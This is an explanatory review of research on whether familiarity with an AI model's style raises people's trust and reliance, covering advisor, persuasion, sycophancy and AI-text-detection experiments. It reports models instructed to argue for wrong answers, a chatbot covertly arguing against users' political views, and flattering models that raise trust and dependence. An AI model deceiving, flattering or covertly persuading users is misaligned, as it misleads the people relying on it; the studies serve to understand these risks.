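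The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback. The advisor's record made no detectable difference to its success rate on the fifth question, which was 90% for the always-right advisor, 88% for the half-right one and 89% for the always-wrong one.

These results were open to doubt because the researchers had run the experiments at different times, so the students might have differed, and because it is easy to change someone's mind about a question they are unsure of. To address both problems in the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and made the fifth question the one that each student had most confidently answered correctly. The students' initial confidence in these answers averaged 95%, and the advisor always argued against these answers.

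With feedback, the always-right advisor persuaded 67% of students to abandon their correct answer, and the always-wrong one persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 3% would have switched by chance, so without feedback, an advisor that had misled students four times still had a lot of influence.

Half of the groups in this experiment had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. Fewer people followed the bare line (17%) than the conversational advisor (42%), but its record still mattered when people received feedback. They followed it 25% of the time if it had been right before and 6% if it had been wrong. A one-line message has almost no style, so people evidently don't need to know a source's style to learn whether it is reliable. On the main measure, the effect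 of a good record was not reliably larger in conversation. The effect on the change in people's confidence, a secondary measure, was about twice as large in conversation (37 points compared with 18), though this difference was only just statistically significant.

Feedback had a similar effect in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, in which people chose between an advisor who was often accurate and one who often agreed with them. In a task about dates, the 29 people who got no feedback chose the agreeing advisor 51% of the time on average, compared with 17% for the 31 people who got feedback.

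Outside the laboratory, users may do better without feedback than Jones and colleagues' students did. Someone who is usually right when she feels sure can judge an assistant's accuracy partly by how often it agrees with her. The experiments deliberately removed that clue, though it would not have helped much on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The letting agent could use it for tenancy law in the region she knows well, but not in the new one, where she has no answers of her own to compare.

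Users could also get feedback by checking answers themselves. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, people often check answers that matter to them professionally or personally but typically accept answers to everyday questions unchecked. If so, they get feedback mainly on questions they already treat with caution, and an assistant could be wrong about small matters for a long time without their noticing.

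### Rejecting an answer without doubting its source

The students without feedback noticed some of the advisor's errors. In the second experiment, if the advisor disagreed with them on the first question, 88% switched when it argued for the right answer and 54% when it argued for the wrong one. Across the first two experiments combined, the figures were 84% and 57%. The advisor had no record yet, so the students must have been responding to what it said about that question.

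This advantage for true answers depended on how sure people were at the start. Jones and colleagues pooled the relevant conversations from all four experiments and estimated the advantage at about 1 percentage point for someone who began 50% confident and 17 points for someone who began 90% confident. Nearly all of this increase came from people who started with the right answer, who were harder to mislead the more confident they were. One-line messages showed no such advantage, which suggests that people caught false answers by hearing someone try to defend them. The advantage also varied across questions. In the third experiment, among students who talked to the advisor without feedback, it was barely visible on the first question (65% compared with 59%) and grew over the next three.

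Someone with no firm view, like the letting agent, should therefore find a wrong answer about as convincing as a right one. Students who resisted some of the always-wrong advisor's early claims still followed it on the fifth question as readily as students whose advisor had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

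*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* found something similar with numerical advice. A machine gave 74 people a series of reliable recommendations, then one implausibly far from where the truth seemed to lie. Before they learned it was wrong, people gave this recommendation an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the one before it, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The recommendation that looked wrong therefore had only about a sixth less influence. Unlike the always-wrong advisor, this machine had been reliable before, so people had some reason to trust it.

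At the end, Jones and colleagues asked participants how often the advisor had been wrong, on a scale from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often). Students in the second experiment who had received no feedback gave 3.0 to the always-right advisor and 4.0 to both the advisor that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong. They seem to have sensed that something was amiss, although they could not tell the last two apart. Yet all three advisors had persuaded them equally often. In the third experiment, by contrast, students without feedback rated the always-wrong advisor as less persuasive and more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it erred did not follow its accuracy.

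Students' opinions of the advisor didn't match their behaviour, even when they received feedback. In the first experiment, they adopted the always-wrong advisor's answer 61% of the time, then rated their willingness to follow it in real life at 2.5 out of 7. In Lee and See's terms, they relied on it more than they trusted it. A survey asking people whether their assistant makes mistakes could therefore make them seem more careful than they are.

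The ratings may also exaggerate what people knew while they were choosing. Jones and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who has rejected an advisor's answer twice can work out afterwards that the advisor must have been wrong at least twice. The rating question may also prompt people to think about the advisor's record for the first time, much as asking students whether they had seen an author's face seemed to make them discount its familiarity.

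### Reliance that starts high

If mere contact with an assistant raised trust, people should have found the advisor more convincing with each conversation, even without feedback. In the second experiment, the advisor's success at convincing people showed no systematic change across the questions. The always-wrong advisor won only 53% of its disagreements over the first four questions, so its success still had room to rise.

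One group in the third experiment looks like an exception. Among students who talked to an always-right advisor and got no feedback, the advisor's success rate rose from 65% on the first question to 100% on the fourth, then fell to 38% on the fifth. But the 100% comes from only 18 disagreements, and students were surest of their answers to the fifth question, so neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence about trust.

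The fourth experiment tested whether a good record raises reliance above its starting point, and compared the model with human advisors. The researchers recruited adults online (average age 37) and gave them all feedback. Each person talked to either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions, without being told which. The advisor was right on either all or half of the first four questions.

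On the first disagreement, before either kind of advisor had a track record, the model persuaded 83% of people and the human advisors persuaded 50%. On the fifth question, a model that had always been right persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People therefore gave the model much more credit for a good record than they gave a person, possibly because the two explained their answers differently. When arguing for a right answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the models. One human advisor told a participant that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". People learned from feedback that such an advisor had picked the right answer, but the explanation gave them little reason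 to expect the advisor to be right again.

For the always-right model, the rise from 83% to 90% was not statistically significant. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because more of the model's answers were true on the first question than on the last. A comparison that reduced this problem found a rise from 74% to 90%, but it was exploratory, and the evidence became marginal when the researchers used a broader starting point. They concluded that trust in language models is "lost rather than gained". Good performance may increase reliance, but most of the reliance was there before the model had shown that it was reliable.

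People may be inclined to follow advice from anyone. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* finds signs that people take advice both because they learn that an advisor is worth following and because they have a fixed bias towards following advice, regardless of how accurate it has been. But a general bias can't explain why the model began so far ahead of the human advisors. Its messages were about four times as long as theirs, and it probably knew more physics.

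Familiarity could be another reason for the high start. Nobody told participants in the fourth experiment that the advisor might be a model, but 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 said afterwards that it was an AI. They may have recognised its style or noticed how fast it wrote. Many had presumably used ChatGPT before, though the exit survey had no question about this. If each additional exposure has less effect, as in Zajonc's experiments, five more conversations should have almost no effect on someone who has already had several hundred with an assistant. For experienced users, an exposure effect would therefore also produce a flat line across five questions.

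The experiments count against the idea that a few more conversations make people trust an AI model more. They don't show whether earlier use of AI had already raised participants' initial trust. Testing that would require people who had hardly ever used an assistant, or a model whose style was new to everyone. The only hint in the data is that people may be less easily persuaded when they recognise an AI. GPT-5 persuaded 89% of the nine people who took it for a human, compared with 69% of those who recognised it as an AI. With so few people in the first group, this difference could easily be chance.

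Jones and colleagues did not set out to study style and never varied it. The always-right and always-wrong advisors were the same model with the same instructions, apart from the answers they had to defend, but their arguments still differed somewhat. The models used more mathematics when defending true answers and were more likely to acknowledge the participant's view when defending false ones. In about 4% of conversations, nearly all of them about false answers, the model conceded.

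The setting also differed from everyday use. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and participants weren't paid for being right. The first three experiments, including both tests without feedback, used students at one American university with an average age of about 21. The model was set up to mislead people, whereas an assistant that gives the wrong notice period usually does so by accident. An accidental error might be easier to catch because the assistant isn't defending it, or harder because it comes with no argument to examine.

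### Longer answers seem more reliable at first sight

Some features of style can raise people's confidence without any history of use. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers to 40 questions each, on academic subjects or trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, which are all old models now. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

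Each answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. It also included a statement of how certain it was. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in each form, so the answers with long explanations were no more accurate than the rest. People were still more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

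Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer more credence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone who is guessing. It averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. In a companion experiment, the models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. Those probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

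Each participant saw all the forms mixed together, so nobody could have got used to one of them during the experiment. Familiarity from outside the experiment can't be ruled out entirely, because the models wrote the long explanations when given no instruction about length. But Steyvers and colleagues cite a study of human writing in which longer peer reviews of scientific papers seemed more persuasive even when they contained the same information. A general habit of mistaking length for substance explains both results without familiarity with AI.

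More text doesn't always make errors harder to spot. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning problems, with an error planted in seven of the answers. The professionals caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. The margins of error were wide, and each problem came with an answer of only one length, so the errors in the medium answers may have been easier to see. The rates are low considering that the researchers had changed only the conclusion of each faulty answer, so a careful reader could have noticed that it did not match the reasoning before it.

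Other recent studies also found that explanations can make wrong answers more acceptable. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two responses they found more trustworthy, and many preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more answers to be correct when they could see a model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust, defined as the share of answers judged correct that were actually wrong, was lowest when the explanation gave both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer.

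*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence followed their accuracy. This seems like contrary evidence, but a style can make people more confident in both right and wrong answers without changing that relationship, much as length did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

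Flattery may work the same way. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, the model's odds of winning the disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when its opening message complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning, after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they could not establish that it caused the difference. If it did, it took effect within about a minute of the participant first meeting the model.

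Length and flattery complicate any test of whether familiarity makes an assistant more convincing. An assistant that writes long, complimentary answers will seem convincing both on the first day and a year later, when its user also knows its style well. Unless researchers compare that user with a newcomer reading the same answers, they could mistake the effect of length and flattery for an effect of familiarity.

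## Does trust in a chatbot grow over days and weeks of use?

Jones and colleagues followed people through five conversations in one sitting, which is too short to show what weeks of use might do. Longer studies have had conflicting results. People who talked to a chatbot on five consecutive days came to see it as more competent and became more willing to act on its advice. But in a four-week trial, people came to like a warm chatbot less and a cold one more, while their ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness stayed about the same. None of these studies varied only people's familiarity with a chatbot's style, so they can show whether trust rises with use but not whether familiarity causes the rise.

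### Five days of advice about relationships

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested what happens when a chatbot adapts to its user. They analysed data from 992 people who had talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version that started every day with no information about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire about their life, values and personality. All three versions were instructed to give short replies without lists or emojis, so the style probably changed little from day to day.

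After each conversation, people chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot, and said on a seven-point scale whether they would act on that day's advice. The table gives the average day-to-day change for the version that knew nothing about the user.

| Rating | Change per day, in scale points | Change per day, standardised (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.15 | 0.19 |
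| Competence | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Would act on its advice | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Appropriateness | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ratings of the other two versions changed at similar rates, except that willingness to act on advice rose somewhat faster with the questionnaire version.

The standardised figures look larger than they would in most studies because Akbulut and colleagues divided each change by the amount a person's own ratings varied around their trend. For closeness, that was about 0.8 points, while the variation between people was about 2.2 points. Relative to the overall spread, closeness rose by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over the whole study. Willingness to act on the advice rose by about a third of a point on its seven-point scale.

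Akbulut and colleagues attribute these increases mainly to repeated exposure, and the pattern fits that explanation. One version of the chatbot kept no information from one day to the next, yet users' opinion of it improved about as much as their opinion of the versions that had information about them. Since that version was the same on the fifth day as on the first, the change must have been in the users. Ratings of appropriateness did not change, so users were not simply rating everything higher as the week went on.

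### What else changes in five days

Exposure in this study means the session number, but the topics also changed across sessions, from describing an ideal relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the last. Planning what to say to a sister gives someone advice she can act on, which describing her ideals may not do. Part of the increase in willingness to act on advice could therefore come from the change in topics.

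People may also have learned how well the chatbot performed. Relationship advice can't be checked against a set of correct answers, and the researchers did not measure its accuracy, but a participant could try a suggestion and see how it went. She might also have become better at explaining her problems and so received better advice. In either case, her higher rating later in the week would be based on evidence about the chatbot, even though she had also become more familiar with its style.

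The study would have needed other groups to separate these explanations. One group could have rated the chatbot on the first and fifth days without using it in between, which would show how far ratings drift without practice. A more informative group would use an equally good chatbot with a different writing style for the first four days, then switch to this one on the fifth. They would have as much practice seeking advice from a machine, and as much experience of good advice, as the original participants, but would not know this chatbot's style.

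The analysis also left out people who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot less, but it excluded only 115 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session. To cancel the average rise in closeness, their ratings would have had to fall by about 1.3 points a day, or more than five points by the end, on a seven-point scale. A bigger concern is that everyone who joined had agreed in advance to talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for a week. Someone who finds that idea unpleasant might react differently to repeated contact.

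On the first day, people who used the version with summaries of earlier conversations were less willing to act on its advice than people who used the version without personal information, by 0.34 points. There were no earlier conversations to summarise yet, so the only difference was that the first version had been instructed to personalise its replies and match the user's tone. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the gap. If so, changing the chatbot's manner affected people's willingness on the first day as much as four more days of use did.

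The study also included one test of behavior. After the last conversation, participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, believing they would earn ten cents for each physically possible use and a bonus if all of them were possible. They could copy suggestions from an AI assistant, but half of these were impossible, such as slicing a loaf of bread or extending a wifi signal. The three groups copied similar numbers of impossible suggestions. The researchers ran this test only once, so they cannot tell from it whether people became less critical over the five days. Giving half of the participants the test on the first day would have done much to answer that question.

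### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Older chatbots tended to lose their appeal quickly. In 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis reported that people who talked repeatedly to Mitsuku, a chatbot that relied on scripted rules, felt less and less of a social bond with it over three weeks. Mitsuku's conversation was limited, so its users may have run out of new things to hear. Modern language models don't have that limitation, but their style can still lose its novelty.

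Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's manner and followed people's reactions for a month. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding more or less of this direction while the model was running, they could make it warm and chatty, with jokes, simulated feelings and claims of personal experience, or cold and formal. This gave them finer control than written instructions, and users could not change the model's manner through conversation.

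The project included 3,534 people in two trials. In the longer one, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot with one of five levels of warmth and a topic, either their personal life or British politics. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

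After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots had dropped by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. A general tendency to like whatever is familiar would have raised both. People seem instead to have got used to each style, finding the warm one less charming and the cold one less off-putting. These results would fit Montoya and colleagues' curve if the warm style had already passed its peak and the cold style hadn't, but they would also fit people gradually adjusting their expectations.

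Ratings of helpfulness are closer to trust in a chatbot's answers. Warm and cold chatbots scored about the same on average, and Kirk and colleagues describe these ratings as stable over the month. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in usefulness that Akbulut and colleagues found, especially since conversations about personal matters, which include relationship advice, came to seem less helpful than political ones over the month, with the gap widening by 0.28 points each time. The difference might be due to the models, since the one in the month-long trial was much smaller than the leading models of its time. It might also be due to timing, since a straight line fitted to 20 conversations could hide an improvement in the first week followed by a slow decline.

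People liked the warm chatbots less over time, but they did not become more willing to give them up. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, since a smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Sadness rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots, while people's sense of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm chatbot were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to a cold one, by 5.83 points out of 100.

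Most of the increase in sadness came in the fourth week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the coming loss more than a slowly growing bond. Some ChatGPT users were similarly upset when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Participants' behaviour also suggests that some attachment had formed. At the end of the study, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

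About 23% of people in the long trial came to want the chatbot more but like it less, while 45% came to both want and like it more. These groupings are rough because each person's trend in wanting is based on only a few weekly answers, though the trend in liking is based on about 20 daily ratings. Still, they suggest that an average for the whole sample can hide opposite trends among individuals.

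People can become attached to a chatbot without trusting what it tells them. The trial's closest measure of reliance combined two questions, which asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. Warm chatbots scored 2.71 points higher than cold ones on this measure. But warmth changed the content of the answers as well as their style. In the researchers' tests of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), the model's score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though these tests covered a somewhat wider range of warmth than the trial did. People may have relied on the warm versions a little more because those versions agreed with them.

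### A dip in the second week

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion on Replika or Character.ai. Once a week for four weeks, participants talked to a plain chatbot that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then rated it on 22 measures, including how intelligent it seemed and how attached they felt to it. Before the study, they had rated their own companions the same way. None of the measures was a trust scale, but perceived intelligence is fairly close to competence.

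In the first week, people rated the new chatbot about as intelligent as their own companion. By the second week they rated it 0.81 points lower, and by the fourth the gap had shrunk to 0.24. Most of the other measures followed the same pattern. Whether familiarity appeared to lower or raise people's opinion of the chatbot therefore depended on which weeks the researchers compared.

People who rated their own companion chatbot highly also tended to rate the new chatbot highly, from the first week onwards. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as experience carrying over from one chatbot to another. It could equally be that some people rate any chatbot generously, regardless of their experience with an earlier one. Everyone in the study already used a companion, so there were no newcomers whose ratings could help distinguish the two explanations.

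Familiarity may not explain the later recovery either. From the second week, the chatbot received the text of each person's earlier conversations, so people were no longer rating quite the same thing. Participants also fell from 110 in the first week to 84 in the fourth. If the people who left were the ones disappointed with the chatbot, the average rating would rise even if nobody changed their rating. The statistical models compared each person with themselves as far as possible, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the people who left gave no later ratings.

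### Trust that rises within half an hour

Trust can also increase within a single task. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues gave 302 people up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new request, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them in the task. Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn, or about half a point over a typical session of between four and five turns. Participants' confidence that they could write the essay on their own fell by 0.115 points per turn.

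Trust stayed close to its starting level for 76.5% of people. The overall increase came mainly from another 15.6%, whose trust ended at least two points higher. These people began at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for the stable group. Part of that difference arises because nobody who starts at 6 can rise by two points on a seven-point scale. But people who started high had plenty of room to fall, and only 1% of the whole sample ended two or more points lower. The overall increase therefore seems real, though its concentration among people who started with less trust doesn't tell us much.

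This is still weak evidence about familiarity. All the participants had used a language model in the past month, so half an hour with another can't have made them much more familiar with the general style. They were also reading the model's work as they went along and could see whether each paragraph was clear and fit the argument, so the ratings could reflect a growing record of usable paragraphs. The letting agent can likewise judge an email that an assistant drafts for her, but she can't tell whether a notice period it gives her is correct just by reading it. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The rating before the task was about language models in general, while the later ones were about this model, and people may trust a tool they are using more than they trust such tools in general.

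People may say they trust a chatbot more without relying on it more. Among Jones and colleagues' students, reliance stayed flat when they got no feedback. The model's replies in the essay study contained no planted wrong answers, so the study could not show whether the writers also became less likely to notice a mistake.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

If long use made people more willing to believe a chatbot, someone could exploit this by having a familiar chatbot slip arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned one group to a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, and a third used the unmodified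 chatbot and then had one conversation openly aimed at persuading them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Even if people had come to trust the chatbot, its covert arguments did not change their opinions much.

This result counts against the more alarming predictions about familiar chatbots, but the study is a weaker test of familiarity than its length suggests. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and most people's conversations with an assistant have little to do with economic policy. The chatbot also had to overcome people's existing opinions on the policy, whereas the letting agent had no view about notice periods. Finally, the study compared groups that had used a chatbot for equally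 long, so it isolates the effect of the covert arguments, and any effect of familiarity would have been present on both sides of the comparison.

We can't tell from this design whether the eight weeks people had already spent with the chatbot made them more receptive to the open conversation. They might have changed their minds just as readily on the first day, because the conversation gave them reasons. The study could have tested this with a fourth group that had the open conversation at the start. The 21 points are evidence that one direct conversation can persuade people, but they don't show whether it persuades them better when they know the chatbot well.

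### People who trust a chatbot use it more

Surveys often find that frequent users trust chatbots more than occasional users do. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey of Edinburgh students, the gap was 0.58 points on a five-point scale. People may use a chatbot more because they already trust it, and this alone could produce a gap of that size.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a group of students trust ChatGPT at 4 out of 5, the other half trust it at 2, and nobody's trust ever changes. If 65% of the more trusting students and 35% of the others become frequent users, average trust is 0.65 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.3 among frequent users and 0.35 × 4 + 0.65 × 2 = 2.7 among the rest. A survey would show a gap of 0.6 points, even though using ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's trust.

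Frequent users may also differ from other people in ways that affect both their use and their trust. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. A third had, and heavy users of AI were about 11 times as likely to have done so as others. Someone who is lonely, or who enjoys new technology, might use a chatbot more and like it more without either causing the other. Asking the same people again a few months later would show whether a change in use came before a change in trust, but only randomly assigning people to different amounts of use can rule out differences between them as the explanation.

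An appealing style can produce the same pattern, because people return to a chatbot that pleases them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In their second experiment with participants, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

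People told they were in the right rated the model's answers as 9% better, trusted its competence 8% more and its moral character 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also became less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so many of them evidently did not recognise the flattery.

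This experiment compared a model that took the person's side with one that took the opposite side, so the figures probably exaggerate how much flattery gains over a neutral answer. In a less one-sided accompanying experiment, 804 people each read one reply to a written dilemma. The reply either excused the person in the dilemma or agreed with an online forum's consensus that the person was in the wrong. Trust was 6% higher after the flattering reply, and the intention to return was again 13% higher. Whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like made much less difference than whether it excused the person.

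Each participant used the model only once, so familiarity with it can't explain any of these results. They show liking on first use, which could later be mistaken for an effect of familiarity. A chatbot that people want to return to will gain more long-term users, who will know its style well but will have trusted it from the start.

This could make a survey show trust growing with use even if no one's trust changed. Suppose two equally accurate chatbots, one flattering and one plain, each start with 1,000 new users. On a seven-point scale, people trust the flattering one at 5.0 and the plain one at 4.5, a difference close to the one Cheng and colleagues found for trust in competence. Each week, 95% of the flattering chatbot's users stay with it, compared with 85% of the plain one's. After ten weeks, about 600 people still use the flattering chatbot and about 200 still use the plain one.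 Average trust has risen from 4.75 among all new users to about 4.88 among those who stayed, because most of them use the flattering chatbot.

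## Do experienced users become warier of AI style?

A familiar style could also put people off. Someone who has read hundreds of an assistant's answers learns to recognise its habits, and may come to find them dull, irritating or suspicious. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn to recognise persuasion tactics and then resist them. Unkelbach's experiments showed that people can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. People also often like things less after encountering them very many times.

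The evidence that experienced users become warier is mixed. An AI model can become less persuasive within a single session, and some frequent users are extremely good at spotting AI text. But in several studies, frequent users thought more highly of AI than other people did.

### A persuader that loses its advantage

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answers. Quiz takers knew their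 partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. But Claude's advantage shrank from about 13 percentage points on the first question to about four on the tenth, or about one point per question. Human persuaders did as well at the end as at the start. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points above the human level and lost about 0.8 points per question.

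Growing wariness of a style would produce this pattern, and Liu and colleagues suggest that repetitive rhetoric may have contributed. A newer Claude model scored each conversation for repetitive phrasing and rhetoric, and Claude's conversations averaged 5.3 while the humans' averaged 3.1. But quiz takers may instead have caught the model defending wrong answers. The researchers had not planned either analysis.

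The results fit the second explanation better. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who followed it fell by 1.58 points per question. When it argued for right answers, the share fell by only 0.45 points, which could be due to chance. If people had simply tired of Claude's manner, they should have resisted its right answers too. Claude's influence also had about as much room to fall in both cases, since compared with people working alone, it raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones.

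Quiz takers also followed Claude less often after it had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed at least 80% confident in the right one (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before). With human persuaders, the rates were almost equal (59.1% after and 60.0% before). This suggests that the drop for Claude didn't arise just because people who are hard to persuade are more likely to have had this experience, since that should have lowered the rate for human persuaders too.

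Style could still have played a part. A person who has become suspicious of polished, confident prose might read each argument more closely and so reject more of the wrong ones without rejecting the right ones.

Students in Jones and colleagues' study, by contrast, kept following an always-wrong advisor when they got no feedback. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. People who took Liu and colleagues' quiz alone got 70% right, far more than students got on Jones and colleagues' questions, so the quiz takers were better able to notice errors.

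### Recognising AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to read nonfiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half to the same titles and subtitles. Four readers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. In a first batch of 60 articles, they identified 57% of the AI articles and mistook about half of the human ones for AI, little better than guessing. The other five, who often used models for writing, identified 93% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI.

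These five went on to judge 300 articles in all without feedback, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. Some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to sound human.

The experts relied most on words that models overuse, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings and a lack of originality. A subtler clue was that journalists keep writing "says", while models vary it with "notes" and "explains". The four other readers mistakenly took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and believed that people write more grammatically than models do. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the experts.

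Frequent use may not fully explain this skill. Of the first five people hired, one edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. People who edit or write for a living may pay unusual attention to prose, whatever their experience of AI. The skill can also fail when models change. One expert caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, then a newer OpenAI model, and none of the o1-pro articles rewritten to sound human.

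In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), frequent use of AI made no detectable difference to how well people told AI text from human text. The researchers showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was the human one. After each pair, they told a randomly chosen group of participants whether their answers were right. This group averaged 65.1% correct and improved during the experiment. The group without feedback averaged 55.4%, not far above chance, and did not improve. People in that group were wrong most often when they felt most certain, with more than half of those answers incorrect.

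Many of these readers seem to have assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when the reader found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, they were about three times as high.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Milička and colleagues asked about AI use of any kind, while Russell and colleagues' experts used it specifically for writing. In Russell and colleagues' study, people who used models only for other tasks were also among those who did badly. Working closely with AI prose may therefore teach people to recognise it when other uses do not. The Czech passages were also only about 100 words long, and the researchers had told GPT-4o to continue a human text in the same style, which would have hidden some of its usual style.

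### Advice that sides with the user

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied how a flattering chatbot affects people's choices. About 1,500 US adults each worked through ten of 30 decision tasks, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. They first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before deciding.

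The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. It still narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected the gap to widen. The gap probably narrowed because the chatbot also raised points that people had neglected.

Among people who used AI at least weekly, the gap narrowed by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among the rest (*p* = 0.02). Experienced users may have learned to discount flattery and keep the useful information, or they may have trusted the chatbot more and so given more weight to its counterarguments.

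Two other findings favour the explanation that weekly users trusted the chatbot more. They rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful and 0.49 more enjoyable than other people did. The researchers also tested a more flattering version of the chatbot, told to help people feel confident in their leanings. If weekly users were better at discounting flattery, this version should still have narrowed the gap more for them than for others, but it narrowed the gap by only about 0.03 standard deviations in both groups.

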